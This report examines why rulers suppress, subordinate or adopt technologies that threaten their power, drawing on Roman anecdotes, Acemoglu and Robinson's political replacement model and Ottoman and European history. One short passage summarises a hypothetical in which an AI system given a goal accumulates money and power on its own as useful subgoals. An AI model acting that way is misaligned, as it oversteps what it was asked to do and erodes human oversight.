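# How Governing Elites Respond to Powerful Technologies They Cannot Fully Control

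## What does it mean for a ruler to be unable to control a technology?

Rulers decide, sometimes on purpose and sometimes by default, which technologies a country may build and who may use them. An invention that makes the country richer or better armed can also weaken the people at the top, who may prefer a poorer or less safe country to one in which they lose their place. These people are the governing elite, the small group whose decisions bind a state and who would lose income, status or safety if replaced. In imperial Rome, the elite was the emperor and the commanders, courtiers and senators close to him. In a modern state, it is usually the leading politicians and some of the officials and officers around them.

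One of the oldest stories on the subject comes from Rome in the first century AD. A craftsman invents unbreakable glass, shows it to the emperor and is killed for it. Three ancient writers tell versions of the story, but they disagree about nearly all the details.

Pliny the Elder, an encyclopedist who died in AD 79, gives the shortest account of flexible glass. In the translation on the website Attalus, somebody in the reign of Tiberius (AD 14 to 37) found a way to blend glass that made it flexible, and his workshop was completely destroyed for fear that copper, silver and gold would lose their value. Pliny mentions no execution, but Petronius describes one in the *Satyricon*, a comic novel. The inventor gives the emperor a glass dish, asks for it back and throws it on the floor. It dents like bronze, and he taps it straight with a little hammer. The emperor asks whether anyone else knows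 how to make such glass. When the man says no, the emperor has him beheaded, because if the knowledge spread "we'd treat gold like dirt". The Latin text of Petronius calls this emperor only "Caesar".

Cassius Dio's third-century *Roman History* tells the story differently again and doesn't mention gold. The inventor is an architect who rights a leaning portico, one of the largest in Rome. He strengthens the foundations, wraps the building in fleeces and thick garments, binds it with ropes and has a crew with windlasses haul it upright. Tiberius admires and envies the feat, so he pays the man, expels him from the city and keeps his name out of the records. Later the exile comes to beg for pardon, drops a crystal goblet on purpose and makes it whole by passing his hands over it, but Tiberius puts him to death.

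There are good reasons to doubt this story. Pliny himself thought it had been repeated more often than authenticated. In Petronius, the speaker is Trimalchio, a rich and ignorant former slave who has just told his dinner guests, wrongly, that Corinthian bronze dates from the fall of Troy, when Hannibal melted down the statues. Eggert (1995), in *Ancient Aluminum Flexible Glass?*, reviewed attempts to identify a real material behind the tale and found that no known glass has the properties described. He traced the popular theory that the cup was aluminium to a Paris lecture of 1864, in which the speaker quoted a general who wanted to contrast the tyrant Tiberius with Napoleon III, whom he presented as a generous patron of invention. Nobody has shown how a Roman could have made the metal. Another theory, that the Romans had learned to toughen glass by quenching it, relied on shattered vessels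 from Cologne, but Eggert attributes their cracks to corrosion in the ground. He concludes that the tale is "just a good story", like the modern one about a company that buys the everlasting razor blade to suppress it.

The tale also doesn't fit what historians now think about Roman technology. *Innovation and Society in the Roman World* (Flohr, 2016) describes how scholars long believed that it stagnated, and how that view has lost much ground since about 2000, though some still question how much the Romans added to what they took over from the Greek East. Glass-blowing was one of the innovations that changed ordinary Roman households. Even though glass remained breakable, Pliny remarks a few paragraphs after the story of the workshop that it has replaced gold and silver for drinking vessels.

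The story does record how Romans imagined an emperor's mind. *Introduction: tales of emperors*, a reply to the classicist Edward Champlin's work on Tiberius, argues that such anecdotes helped people to understand and criticise one-man rule, whether or not the events took place. In one example, a fisherman climbed the trackless back of Capri to bring Tiberius a huge mullet. The emperor, terrified, had the man's face scrubbed with the fish. The gift was harmless, but someone carrying a knife could have reached him the same way. Petronius's emperor reasons in a similar way when he asks who else knows the method, since killing the inventor removes the invention only if nobody else knows how to make it.

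### Three ways of losing control

A ruler controls a technology to the extent that he can decide who uses it, who makes and runs it, and what it does. He may have some of these powers without the others.

A technology may strengthen the ruler's rivals. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) gives the example of the samurai, Japan's warrior class, after the Meiji restoration of 1868. Though superb swordsmen, they were no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles and artillery, and they lost their social standing along with their military value. The same rifles strengthened the government that issued them, so it makes little sense to call a technology uncontrollable without saying who cannot control it. Innovation can also make incumbents easier to replace, which gives them a reason to block it. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson call this the "political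 replacement effect".

A ruler may also come to depend on the people who make or run the technology. The leading example, which is still partly a forecast, is dependence on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models of their time. Carvalho expects that if such models continue to require enormous capital and closely held knowledge, a few companies will supply a large part of the world's cognitive work. They could then disrupt a country as a general strike does, by denying it access to critical applications. He adds that this power depends on how hard it is for competitors to catch up. If imitation is cheap, a government that one company cuts off can go to another. This kind of dependence is older than machines. In the same chapter as the story of the architect, Dio writes that no public business went forward without the knowledge of Sejanus,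 the commander of Tiberius's guard. Sejanus illustrates the guardianship dilemma, in which a force strong enough to protect the ruler is also strong enough to overthrow the ruler.

The last possibility is that the technology itself acts against instructions. Older technologies could harm their owners by accident, as when a powder magazine exploded, but an AI system that plans its own steps might find a way around its orders. In Carvalho's example, people give a system a goal and let it choose its own subgoals. It finds that money and power help with almost any goal and starts to accumulate them, though nobody asked it to and it need not bear any ill will. People still disagree about how likely this risk is.

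How much this matters to a government depends on how capable AI systems become. Transformative AI is AI that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Carvalho defines "artificial general intelligence" by ability rather than effect, as AI that can perform as well as any human across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

The three failures can also occur together. Carvalho begins with an episode of the animated series *Love, Death & Robots* in which a laboratory accident produces a superintelligent yogurt. It demands a lease on Ohio and threatens to take its knowledge to China if the United States government refuses. It then gives the government a plan to clear the national debt. The government bungles the plan, and the yogurt demands supreme executive power in exchange for rescuing the economy, having wanted all along to get into space. Carvalho prefers to read the yogurt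 as the human elite that will come out of the AI revolution with new forms of power, though he supposes most viewers take it for the AI. He asks "who controls those who control the AI".

### Four responses

A ruler who sees such a danger coming can do four broad things about it.

Suppression means stopping people from building, using or spreading the technology, or destroying a dangerous ally. When Petronius's emperor does this, he removes the threat but also loses the glass.

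A ruler who subordinates a technology keeps it in use and takes command of its makers, operators or workings. Carvalho points out that states have nationalised factories or taken control of them during major wars, when industrial production became essential to national security. In the Second World War, Henry Ford's plants switched from making cars to making bombers. A ruler who needs the product will usually prefer subordination to suppression, as long as he has some hold over the people who make it.

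Free adoption means letting the technology spread without special conditions, because the ruler either sees no threat or judges that the gains outweigh the threat. Ordinary blown glass seems to have spread through the Roman world this way. Pliny, at least, mentions no emperor who hindered it.

In the remaining case, shared control by agreement, the ruler accepts limits that he cannot lift alone, and others accept limits in return. Two states that let each other's inspectors into their arsenals share control in this sense, as do a government and a company under a contract that binds both. In practice, shared control can be hard to distinguish from subordination. Carvalho predicts that security concerns will turn the largest AI companies into public-private partnerships inside the security state, which would count as shared control only if the companies could still say no.

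Rulers seldom choose just one of these, because a technology has several parts: a product, a method, the people who know the method, and the people who buy the result. Dio's Tiberius treats the parts differently. He accepts the repaired portico and pays for it, but he exiles the man who knows how to do it again and suppresses his name so effectively that Dio cannot supply it. He has the man executed later, after a second demonstration. A modern government could similarly let the public use an AI model, put the version its army uses under military command, forbid exports of the chips behind it, and negotiate with a rival state over the most dangerous applications. It would then be more useful to ask how the government treated each part of the technology, and whose power each measure reduced, than to ask whether it "suppressed" or "adopted" AI.

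### Self-protection and public protection

A ruler may restrict a technology because it threatens the public, the ruler, or both. If the ruler fears for the public, a safer design or a competent inspector should be enough to get the restriction lifted. If the ruler fears losing power, making the technology safer for the public will not help, and making it more useful to ordinary people may even increase the threat.

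It is hard to tell from outside whether a ruler restricts a technology to protect the public or to keep power. A restriction can do both, since a weapon that could bring down a government could also start a civil war. Rulers also have every reason to cite public safety whatever their motive. Dio reports that Tiberius banished the actors from Rome because they kept debauching women and "stirring up tumults". That may have been the true reason, since riots at the theatre hurt people. But Romans also went to the theatre to laugh at their emperor. *Introduction* discusses a line from a farce, recorded by the biographer Suetonius, that mocked Tiberius as a lecherous old goat and spread through the city. Tiberius could have cited the riots even if he mainly wanted to stop the jokes.

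Secrecy makes this worse because the ruler often holds the only evidence of how dangerous the technology is. Successful suppression also prevents anyone from finding out what would have happened without it. Some rulers sincerely believe that the country would fall apart without them, so even they could not separate the two motives.

To tell whether a restriction is meant to protect the public or the ruler, we need evidence that is more likely under one motive than the other. Official justifications fail that test. The details of the rule are more useful, starting with its exemptions. If the danger is to the public, exemptions should go to people who can handle the technology safely or who need it for a purpose that outweighs the risk. If the danger is to the ruler, they will tend to go to the loyal. According to Cassius Dio, Tiberius banned the use of gold vessels early in his reign, except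 in sacred ceremonies. That exemption was based on purpose. An exemption for the emperor's dinner companions would have suggested that loyalty mattered more.

It also matters whether the rule binds the ruler. In judging the ban on gold vessels, it would help to know whether the emperor used them himself. But a government that keeps samples of a deadly virus in two state laboratories and forbids everyone else to hold them may well make the public safer, because each additional holder adds another chance of an accident. Exempting the ruler is more suspicious when the ruler's own use is one of the dangers, as with tools for spying on citizens.

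A restriction is more likely to be a response to a real danger if it ends when the danger does. Ford went back to making cars in 1945. If the government had kept command of the plants in peacetime, the war would have looked more like a pretext. But some dangers do not end, and the ruler is often the one who announces whether they have. An expiry date set at the start is therefore better evidence of the ruler's motive than a promise to reconsider, and so is a court or legislature that can end the restriction against the ruler's wishes.

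These signs make one answer more likely but do not settle the matter, as the story of the flexible glass shows if one takes Petronius's version at face value. The emperor exempts nobody from the ban, including himself. But the ban can never end, because the secret died with its owner. The ban protects the price of gold. The emperor had a great deal of gold, but so did many of his subjects, and anyone with savings in coin would have suffered if the metal had become worthless overnight. Trimalchio explains the execution without blaming the emperor, then boasts about his silver cups.

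## Why would a ruler refuse a technology that makes the country richer?

The emperor in Petronius's story destroys the unbreakable glass to protect the price of gold. He could have put the craftsman in a palace workshop and sold the cups. A ruler who can tax an invention or seize its profits seems to have good reason to welcome it, because a richer country has more for him to take. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) try to explain why some rulers still refuse.

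Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain such refusals by what they call the political replacement effect. A ruler who has lost office cannot tax the new wealth, so if an innovation endangers his position enough, he does better to keep ruling a poor country than to risk losing power in a rich one. The name adapts an idea from the economics of firms. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that an established firm gains less from an innovation than a newcomer does, because the new profits partly replace profits the firm already earns.

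### The model

The model has citizens, a ruler (the incumbent), and an endless supply of people who could replace him. All of them care only about income, and they value income in the next period at a fraction β of income now. Each citizen produces an amount A, which represents the state of technology. Acemoglu and Robinson count new legal systems as technology, as well as new machines. An innovation raises A to αA, where α is greater than 1, and costs nothing to adopt. The ruler lives on taxes. He can take at most a share τ of output, because at a higher rate citizens would move into work he cannot tax. If he loses office, he receives no income in any later period.

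Each period starts with the previous period's technology. The ruler first decides whether to adopt the innovation (x = 1) or refuse it (x = 0). Chance then determines how much it would cost the country to replace him. The citizens see this cost and either keep him (p = 0) or replace him (p = 1). If they replace him, his successor makes a new decision about the innovation, written x̂. Whoever holds office at the end of the period sets the tax rate T, always at the maximum, τ. A successor always adopts the innovation, because he is already in office for that period and it gives him more to tax.

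Replacing the ruler costs zA if he has refused the innovation and z′A if he has adopted it. This cost can be negative, since a country may gain by removing an incompetent ruler. Both z and z′ are random, with z′ equally likely to fall anywhere between µ − ½ and µ + ½, and z anywhere between γµ − ½ and γµ + ½. The term µ measures the ruler's advantage over his challengers. He has none at µ = 0, and the higher µ is, the harder he is to remove. The term γ, which is at least 1, measures how much of this advantage innovation destroys. If γ = 1, innovation does not weaken him. If γ = 2, replacing a ruler who has refused costs on average twice as much as replacing one who has adopted.

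Without this difference in costs, rulers would not block new technology, because adopting it would bring them both revenue and popularity. Acemoglu and Robinson give several reasons to expect the difference. New technology may enrich people outside the elite, who then use the money to seek power. It may also change where revolt is likely. A ruler with a limited army can station it in the provinces he knows to be rebellious, but after a great economic change he no longer knows where trouble will start and has to spread the same troops over the whole country. And a ruler who has survived several challenges probably suits the conditions he rules in, but he may not suit new ones.

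Some evidence from India indicates that a technology can strengthen outsiders. *Technological Change and Political Turnover* examines the green revolution, the spread of high-yielding crops, using when the crops arrived and how well each district suited them. It finds that the crops played a pivotal role in the rise of agrarian opposition parties and the decline of single-party dominance. This supports the assumption that a new technology can make rulers easier to replace, but it does not show that rulers who expect to lose power this way will block the technology.

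Citizens compare what they would produce under the ruler with what they would produce under a successor, minus the loss from replacing the ruler. If the ruler has adopted the innovation, a successor would not raise output further, so they remove the ruler only when that loss, z′, is below 0. If he has refused, a successor would introduce the innovation, so they remove the ruler whenever the loss, z, is below the gain from the innovation, α − 1. The ruler therefore survives with probability ½ + µ if he adopts and ½ + γµ − (α − 1) if he refuses. Refusing lowers his chance of survival by α − 1, but it keeps his advantage at γµ instead of µ.

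A ruler who adopts and survives has α times as much to tax. He adopts if

αP[½ + µ] ≥ P[½ + γµ − (α − 1)]

and blocks if not. The P[ ] only keeps each number between 0 and 1, as a probability must be. While both numbers lie inside those limits, the condition for blocking simplifies to

γ > α + (3/2)(α − 1)/µ.

A ruler is more likely to block an innovation if it would bring only a small improvement or take away much of his protection.

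Acemoglu and Robinson also show that a planner who cared only about total output would always adopt, so every refusal in the model leaves the country poorer than it could be. In this basic version the refusals never stop. The condition does not contain A, so economic growth does not end them. A newcomer adopts the available innovation when he takes office, then blocks the next one as the incumbent.

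### Which rulers block?

The article's main result is that rulers of intermediate strength are the most likely to block an innovation. Suppose that an innovation raises output by 10 per cent (α = 1.1) and that γ = 2. These values are illustrative and do not come from the article.

A ruler with no advantage (µ = 0) survives with probability 0.5 if he adopts the technology and 0.4 if he refuses. He adopts, because citizens can easily replace him and will do so if he withholds the gain. A ruler with µ = 0.3 survives with probability 0.8 if he adopts and is certain to survive if he refuses. Even with 10 per cent more revenue, adopting is worth only 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 to him, against 1 for refusing, so he blocks the technology. At µ = 0.45, the chance of surviving adoption is 0.95, and the ruler adopts because 1.1 × 0.95 is slightly more than 1. With these numbers, rulers block the technology when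 µ is between about 0.17 and 0.41.

The strongest ruler adopts the technology because his probability of keeping office cannot exceed 100 percent, so refusing would raise it by only five percentage points. The simplified condition with γ on the left omits this limit, and anyone who used it alone would wrongly conclude that he blocks the technology too.

Acemoglu and Robinson then add what they call political stakes. The ruler now also receives a rent R in every period, such as income from land worked by serfs, which does not grow with technology. Output becomes Ah, where h is the skill and education of the workforce. If N is the chance of survival after refusing and I the chance after innovating, the ruler adopts once A has reached the threshold

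A* = [(N − I)/(αI − N)] × [(1 − βαI)/(1 − βI)] × R/(τh).

This applies when innovation endangers the ruler (N is greater than I) but the extra revenue could still make up for the danger (αI is greater than N). If αI is no greater than N, he never adopts. A higher R raises the threshold, because a ruler with a large fixed income from office has more to lose and the innovation does not increase that income. Constitutional limits on what rulers can extract lower the threshold. An educated workforce also lowers it, by making industry more productive relative to the old rents. But if educated people find it easier to organise against him, a ruler may have the same reason to refuse schools as to refuse machines.

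A country can escape stagnation if incumbent rulers stop blocking innovation once the level of technology, A, passes a threshold. Each change of ruler brings in an innovation that raises A a little, so the country eventually reaches the threshold, though Acemoglu and Robinson warn that this may take a very long time.

A foreign threat can make a ruler less likely to block innovation, because backwardness puts him personally in danger. In the model's last extension, the ruler learns of a single threat of invasion, in which he would lose everything. The enemy's technology is δ times the country's own level in the previous period, and φ measures how serious the threat is. The ruler escapes invasion with probability 1/(φδ) if he refuses the innovation and α/(φδ) if he adopts it, with both probabilities capped at 1.

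The effect is limited because adoption multiplies the ruler's chance of escape by at most α. In the example above, the relative value of adopting for the ruler with µ = 0.3 would rise from 0.88 to at most 0.97. That is still below 1, so he would keep blocking even with an enemy at the border. A ruler with µ = 0.35 could change his mind, because the relative value for him can rise from 0.935 to 1.03.

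### A simplified example

A cruder version of the argument, devised for this report, makes the value of office over many years easier to follow. Suppose a ruler receives a yearly rent R, meaning his whole income from office. He survives each year into the next with probability s, and he values next year's income at δ = 0.95 of this year's. (This δ corresponds to β in the article and is unrelated to foreign enemies.) The value of office is the sum of his expected discounted income over all years, V = R/(1 − δs). A new technology would raise R from 100 to 110.

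| Ruler | s if he refuses | s if he adopts | V if he refuses | V if he adopts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened | 0.90 | 0.80 | 690 | 458 | Block |
| Contested | 0.50 | 0.48 | 190 | 202 | Adopt |
| Entrenched | 0.99 | 0.985 | 1,681 | 1,712 | Adopt |
| Threatened, with a foreign enemy | 0.75 | 0.80 | 348 | 458 | Adopt |

The threatened ruler refuses a technology that would raise his yearly rent by a tenth because he would expect to stay in power for far fewer years. To accept a fall in his yearly chance of staying in power from 0.90 to 0.80, he would need the technology to raise his rent from 100 to about 166. For a rent of 110, he would accept a fall only to about 0.885.

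The contested ruler has little future in power to protect, so he adopts the technology for the money, even though adopting it slightly lowers his chance of survival in this example. In Acemoglu and Robinson's own model, adoption raises a strongly contested ruler's chance of survival, which gives him even more reason to adopt.

The entrenched ruler adopts this technology because it hardly affects his security. But he holds the most valuable office of all, and he would refuse if his yearly chance of survival fell from 0.99 to anything below about 0.984. A different invention that threatened the source of his security could lead him to block it, so knowing how safe a ruler is today is not enough to predict whether he will refuse a new technology.

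In the last row, the enemy cuts the value of refusing the technology from 690 to 348. Adopting it is still worth 458, as in the first row, and the technology is no safer for the ruler at home. The example assumes that the technology removes the foreign danger completely; if it removed only part, the case for adopting would be weaker.

### Losing money and losing power

An older explanation is that people who would lose money from a new technology block it. For example, a monopolist wants to keep out a rival with a better product, and skilled artisans want to keep out a machine that does their work. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) call this the economic-losers hypothesis in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*. The economist Simon Kuznets discussed the idea, the economic historian Joel Mokyr developed it at length, and Per Krusell and José-Víctor Ríos-Rull turned it into a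 formal model.

Acemoglu and Robinson make two arguments against the idea that economic losers block new technology. First, such losers seldom stop a major change. The Luddites, weavers who had lost their work to mechanisation, are the most famous of the artisans who tried, and they failed. Second, losers with the power to block a technology could instead allow it and use that power to tax it. By that reasoning, protecting the price of gold was a poor reason for Petronius's emperor to kill a man whose trade he could have taxed.

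They conclude that the people to watch are political losers, who have power now and would have less of it after the change. The 2000 paper contains a small model of the difference. A monopolist also runs the government, and a rival has a better way to make the monopolist's product. The monopolist can pay a cost C to keep the rival out. He then stays in power with probability q. If he lets the rival in, he stays in power with probability s, which is no higher than q. Power allows him to collect a tax T from the citizens. His profit from the old technology is Π, and the most he could raise by taxing the rival is T*. He blocks if

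(q − s)T + Π − sT* > C.

Suppose he is sure of power either way, so that q and s are both 1. The left side then simplifies to Π − T*. If the new technology is much better than the old, the tax on the rival brings in more than his own business did, so he has no reason to block it. He stops manufacturing and lives on the tax revenue. If s is well below 1, he may lose power before he can collect that revenue, so blocking can leave him better off.

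In the same formula, economic losses matter more than the paper's title suggests. When the new technology is only slightly better, T* is smaller than Π, and even a perfectly secure ruler may block it to protect his profits. The same can happen when the new industry is hard to tax. Acemoglu and Robinson concede that taxation may be limited, but they think a group strong enough to stop an innovation could usually win a share of the gains afterwards. That is plausible for factories, which stay where they are, but less so for a business that can move abroad.

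Their historical evidence is that industrialisation threatened landowners' incomes across Europe. Landowners resisted it in Russia and Austria-Hungary, where it also threatened their rule, but did not resist it in Britain.

### Why citizens cannot pay the ruler to step aside

In the simplified example, the threatened ruler loses 232 by adopting the technology (690 − 458). If the citizens would gain 500, it seems they could pay him 300 to allow it, and everyone would be better off. He would be rich even if he then lost office.

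The Coase theorem holds that if property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people will bargain their way to the most productive arrangement, whoever owns what at the start. In *Why not a political Coase theorem*, Acemoglu (2003) asks why politics does not work like this. He blames a commitment problem, in which a bargain that would benefit both sides fails because one side cannot be held to its promise later. Most contracts hold because the state enforces them, but here the state is one of the parties, and no court or police force can make it keep its promise.

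In fact, neither side can be held to its promise. If the citizens pay in advance, the ruler still commands the army, so he can keep the 300, refuse the technology anyway and ask for more. If they agree to pay him after he has left power, the new government has no need to honour the agreement, and he can no longer force it to. He refuses the deal because he can foresee this.

Growth can make the ruler's promises harder to keep. In a repeated version of the bargain, Acemoglu finds that if current output is too large, the ruler would rather seize it all at once than keep to the agreed tax. To prevent this, citizens may have to invest less than they would like.

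Reputation and constitutions are partial remedies. A ruler who breaks his word may suffer for it in later dealings with citizens, and a constitution can make some promises more believable. But reputation does little to protect a ruler who gives up power, because he leaves only once and has nothing to withhold afterwards if promises to him are broken. He does better to keep some power, such as a seat with a veto, than to accept a promised pension, because he can use the veto to protect his money. Acemoglu and Robinson say the House of Lords guaranteed the security of British landowners' interests until Herbert Asquith's Liberal government in the early twentieth century.

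*The Political Coase Theorem*, a laboratory experiment, supports the general point. Giving players more opportunities to make binding commitments improved the group's results, even when they had to redistribute political power to use those opportunities. But the players had an experimenter to enforce the rules, which a ruler and his subjects lack.

### Objections to the model

A real governing elite is a group that may include landowners, generals, officials and bankers. An invention that ruins some of them will enrich others, so it is unclear whose chances of survival the ruler is supposed to be calculating.

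The best way to defend Acemoglu and Robinson's model when the elite is divided is to apply it to each faction separately. Those who expect to keep their position through the change will support it, and those who expect to lose it will resist. The ruler has to judge which of them could remove him. He may even welcome a technology because it weakens his rivals within the elite. Japan's government stripped the great lords of their powers while it industrialised, and left much of the new industry to a few families close to the state. Applied this way, the model keeps its logic but loses some of its predictive power, since nobody can use it without knowing which alliances will form. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge this. They attribute the security of Germany's landowners to a pact with the industrialists, the coalition of "Iron and Rye", and say that their theory needs a companion theory of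 how such coalitions arise.

A government may also reject a useful technology because it mistakenly believes the technology is worthless, even if it does not fear losing power. Acemoglu treats this as a rival theory, in which countries choose differently because their leaders hold different beliefs about what works. On that view, North Korea's rulers chose state ownership because they expected it to make the country prosper, and South Korea's rulers happened to guess better.

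Honest error can explain why a ruler first rejects a technology. It is less convincing as an explanation for a policy that lasts decades while neighbouring countries grow rich, because by then the evidence is clear. Acemoglu argues that most bad policies persist because they suit the people in power. The replacement effect also applies when a ruler wrongly believes that a technology will bring him down, because he has the same motive to block it as a ruler who is right.

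Even so, a small difference in what the ruler believes can reverse his decision. The threatened ruler in the example should adopt the technology if he expects his yearly chance of survival to fall from 0.90 to 0.89, and refuse it if he expects 0.88. No adviser can forecast a revolution to within one percentage point. So in close cases the decision will depend on the ruler's temperament and on whom he listens to, and an outsider will find it hard to tell a cautious calculation from a mistake.

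A ruler may also foresee the danger correctly but accept it because it is far off. Britain's landed elite eventually lost power, and in a footnote to a 2002 draft of the article, Acemoglu and Robinson ask why it had not blocked industry to prevent this. They answer that gradual concessions kept the elite in control for at least another century. At an annual discount factor of 0.95, a loss a hundred years away counts for less than one per cent of the same loss today.

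The hardest objection to answer is that one can classify countries to fit the theory once their outcomes are known. Acemoglu and Robinson place Britain and, from the 1850s, Germany among the countries with entrenched elites, the nineteenth-century United States among those with strong competition, and Russia and Austria-Hungary in between. Yet a tsar who appointed every minister himself looks more entrenched than British landowners who had to work through a parliament. Since countries at both ends of the scale adopt new technology in the model, a critic may suspect that Russia was put in the middle because it blocked such technology. The draft presents the two routes to development, secure elites or fierce competition, as a noteworthy implication of the theory, but they also make it harder to refute. The same problem arises with Russia's change of policy after its defeat in the Crimean War,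 because the article treats the defeat as both a foreign threat and a blow to the monarchy's position at home, and either could explain the change.

Acemoglu and Robinson call their historical readings speculative and ask for statistical tests. Leonida, Patti and Navarra (2012), in *Testing the political replacement effect*, ran one on 102 countries between 1980 and 2005. They report strong support for the model's prediction that the extent of reform does not simply rise or fall with political competition. This is the best answer to the charge of hindsight, because it is much harder to fit each country to the theory by hand in a sample of that size. However, the study covers only market-oriented reform. Acemoglu and Robinson count reforms as "technology", but a government that lets in foreign banks might still restrict printing presses. To test the model on inventions, researchers would have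 to rate each government's hold on power before looking at what it did, perhaps by how often its predecessors had been overthrown.

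## Have rulers really suppressed technologies, and what followed?

The Ottoman ban on printing is one of the best-known examples of a ruler refusing an invention, but it may be a legend. In the usual account, Sultan Bayezid II forbade printing in 1485, about thirty years after Gutenberg's Bible, and his son Selim I renewed the order in 1515 and made printing punishable by death. Muslims in the empire went on copying books by hand until 1727, when Sultan Ahmed III licensed a press in Istanbul. This account fits the political replacement effect very well.

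### The Ottoman printing press

Nobody has found either decree. Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin believe that the sultans did restrict printing, but even they do not rely on the decrees in *The political economy of mass printing* (2012). The scholar Mystakidis mentioned such an edict in a Turkish historical journal in 1911. Five years later, Efdaleddin Tekiner objected in the same journal that Mystakidis could not have seen it, because the Ottoman archives hold no edicts from before 1553.

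Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, traces the story that the sultans banned printing to a rumour in early modern Europe, which Ottomans took up in the nineteenth century and historians made standard in the twentieth. In a summary that the blog Marginal Revolution (2023) reprints, she argues that the surviving sources do not support such a ban, and that European scholars inferred one while trying to explain what they saw as Ottoman inadequacy. An early European account, quoted by Pearse (2009) in *Printing banned by Islam?*, claims that the Turks had a religious objection to printing, believing that their scriptures would no longer be scriptures if printed. It also claims that they rejected public clocks for fear of weakening the muezzins, who call Muslims to prayer.

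There is better evidence of what the sultans allowed. Jewish refugees from Spain and Portugal opened a press in Istanbul in 1493, and Armenians opened one in the 1560s. Each group printed in its own alphabet. In 1588 two Italian merchants received permission to import books. The empire lacked printing in Arabic letters, which Ottoman Turkish also used, until the eighteenth century.

Coşgel and colleagues explain this gap by the sultan's need for legitimacy. In their model, a ruler collects a share of what the country produces, and the share depends on how willingly people pay. Ottoman clerics raised it by preaching loyalty and ruling on which taxes were lawful. Ebu's-su'ud, the chief jurist under Süleyman the Lawgiver, held that a tithe need not be a tenth and could be as high as a half. Much of the clerics' influence came from their control of teaching, which they did aloud, from master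 to pupil. If people could learn from cheap books instead, the sultan might end up with a smaller share of a larger output.

Let θ measure how productively people may use the technology, from 1 (a complete ban) up to a maximum θ*. Output grows in proportion to θ, and the ruler's share in proportion to e^(kθ), where k is negative if the technology damages his legitimacy. His revenue is then proportional to θe^(kθ), which is highest at θ = −1/k. Suppose, for illustration, that free use would double output (θ* = 2) and that k = −0.7. The ruler's revenue is 0.497 under a ban and 0.493 under free use, but 0.526 if he allows the technology up to θ = 1.43. He would ban it only if k were −1 or lower.

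The Ottomans had something like a partial restriction on printing. Coşgel and colleagues add that it was easier to police which alphabet printers used than to read every title. The ruler in their model is also in less danger than the one in Acemoglu and Robinson's, because he risks losing revenue rather than his office.

They use the same reasoning to explain why the Ottomans adopted guns quickly, since guns helped them conquer land and collect taxes. The Ottomans learned of firearms in the 1380s, and by the middle of the sixteenth century most janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry, carried them. The provincial cavalry got them later because early guns were awkward to use on horseback and the government wanted to limit the spread of weapons in the countryside. In western Europe, kings depended less on the Church for their legitimacy, and a printer expelled by one ruler could move to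 another's territory. The scribes' guild of Paris delayed printing for only twenty years.

The strongest evidence for an earlier restriction is the licence granted to İbrahim Müteferrika and a partner in 1727. It promised that printing would be "unveiled like a bride" and would "not again be hidden". Coşgel and colleagues infer from this that the sultan was lifting a ban. But a government can license a new trade without having banned it before, and the wording could be a flourish in a document that lists as many as ten benefits of printing, according to Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution*.

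The chief jurist's ruling on the licence excluded books on Islamic law, theology, commentary on the Qur'an and the sayings of the Prophet, which were the clerics' own subjects. It also appointed three judges to check the printed texts and a sheikh to oversee the proofreading. But Başaran (2023), in *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition*, finds little sign that clerics opposed the press. The people who revived it after Müteferrika died were mostly senior clerics, and calligraphers found work there as well. Her evidence comes from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, so it does not show what clerics thought in 1485.

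Ottoman presses printed few books from 1727 to 1800, which suggests that a ban had not been holding back eager readers. Müteferrika published 17 books before he fell ill in 1743, and other printers added 16 over the rest of the century. Coşgel and colleagues accept that demand was low, since perhaps 2 or 3 per cent of Ottomans could read even around 1800, but they argue that printing would still have made the empire richer. They are probably right, but if the gain was small, the sultans gave up little, and a slight worry about the clerics or a lack of interest would be enough to explain the delay. Printing grew in the nineteenth century, after the state allowed religious titles in 1802. Six new presses printed 278 books in the decade after 1831.

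The delay may still have done harm in the long run. Broadstreet's *Ottoman Governance and Development* reports research on central and eastern Europe that links Ottoman rule to lower education, partly through the late spread of the press. By 1700, the empire had very few presses for its size. It is hard to separate cause from effect, because printers have little reason to set up shop where few people can read.

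### Railways and factories in Austria and Russia

Emperor Francis I of Austria rejected plans for a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". His officials had already concluded from the French Revolution that factories would create a class of workers with revolutionary ideas, and they preferred to keep the population on the land. In Russia, Count Kankrin, finance minister to Tsar Nicholas I, complained that railways encouraged "frequent and useless travel, thus fostering the restless spirit of our age".

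Acemoglu and Robinson collect these remarks from historians as evidence that both monarchies blocked industry to stay in power. They add that elites in both countries lived largely off land and unfree peasant labour. A revolutionary government could easily confiscate an estate, so these landowners had more to lose than a merchant who could move his money abroad.

The two monarchies' record of building railways is more mixed. Francis licensed a horse-drawn railway between Linz and Budweis in 1824, and it was running by 1832, although Acemoglu and Robinson write that Austria's first line had to wait until he died in 1835. Nicholas allowed a short line from St Petersburg to the palace at Tsarskoye Selo, which opened in 1837. He then overruled most of his ministers to order the line from St Petersburg to Moscow, which opened in 1851. Acemoglu and Robinson count only one Russian line in his thirty-year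 reign. Nicholas saw that the Moscow line could carry troops. Kankrin, his finance minister, was among those he overruled, and also doubted that railways were worth the money. Russia still had only about 1,000 kilometres of track when Nicholas died.

Economic historians also disagree about the damage. Acemoglu and Robinson describe a consensus that the Austrian state's opposition was the main reason for the empire's slow growth. David Good and John Komlos have both argued that Austrian industry was growing well before the revolution of 1848. If they are right, Francis hindered industry less than his dislike of it would suggest.

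Prussia's rulers began with much the same fears. The state distrusted railways at first and had little interest in industry without a military use. The Junkers, the landowners of eastern Prussia, opposed factories there because they expected the factories to spread socialism. Their attitude changed in the 1850s, when they allied with the industrialists, and the institutions of the new German Empire later safeguarded their interests. Prussia held 17 of the 58 votes in the federal council, enough for its conservatives to block most national laws they disliked. From the 1870s, tariffs protected the Junkers' grain.

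British landowners needed less persuading because many had money in trade as well as land, and they had few feudal rights left to lose. But England's rulers had once been as nervous as Austria's. Acemoglu and Robinson quote the historian Christopher Hill, who described the official attitude to industry in the early seventeenth century as "hostile, or at best indifferent."

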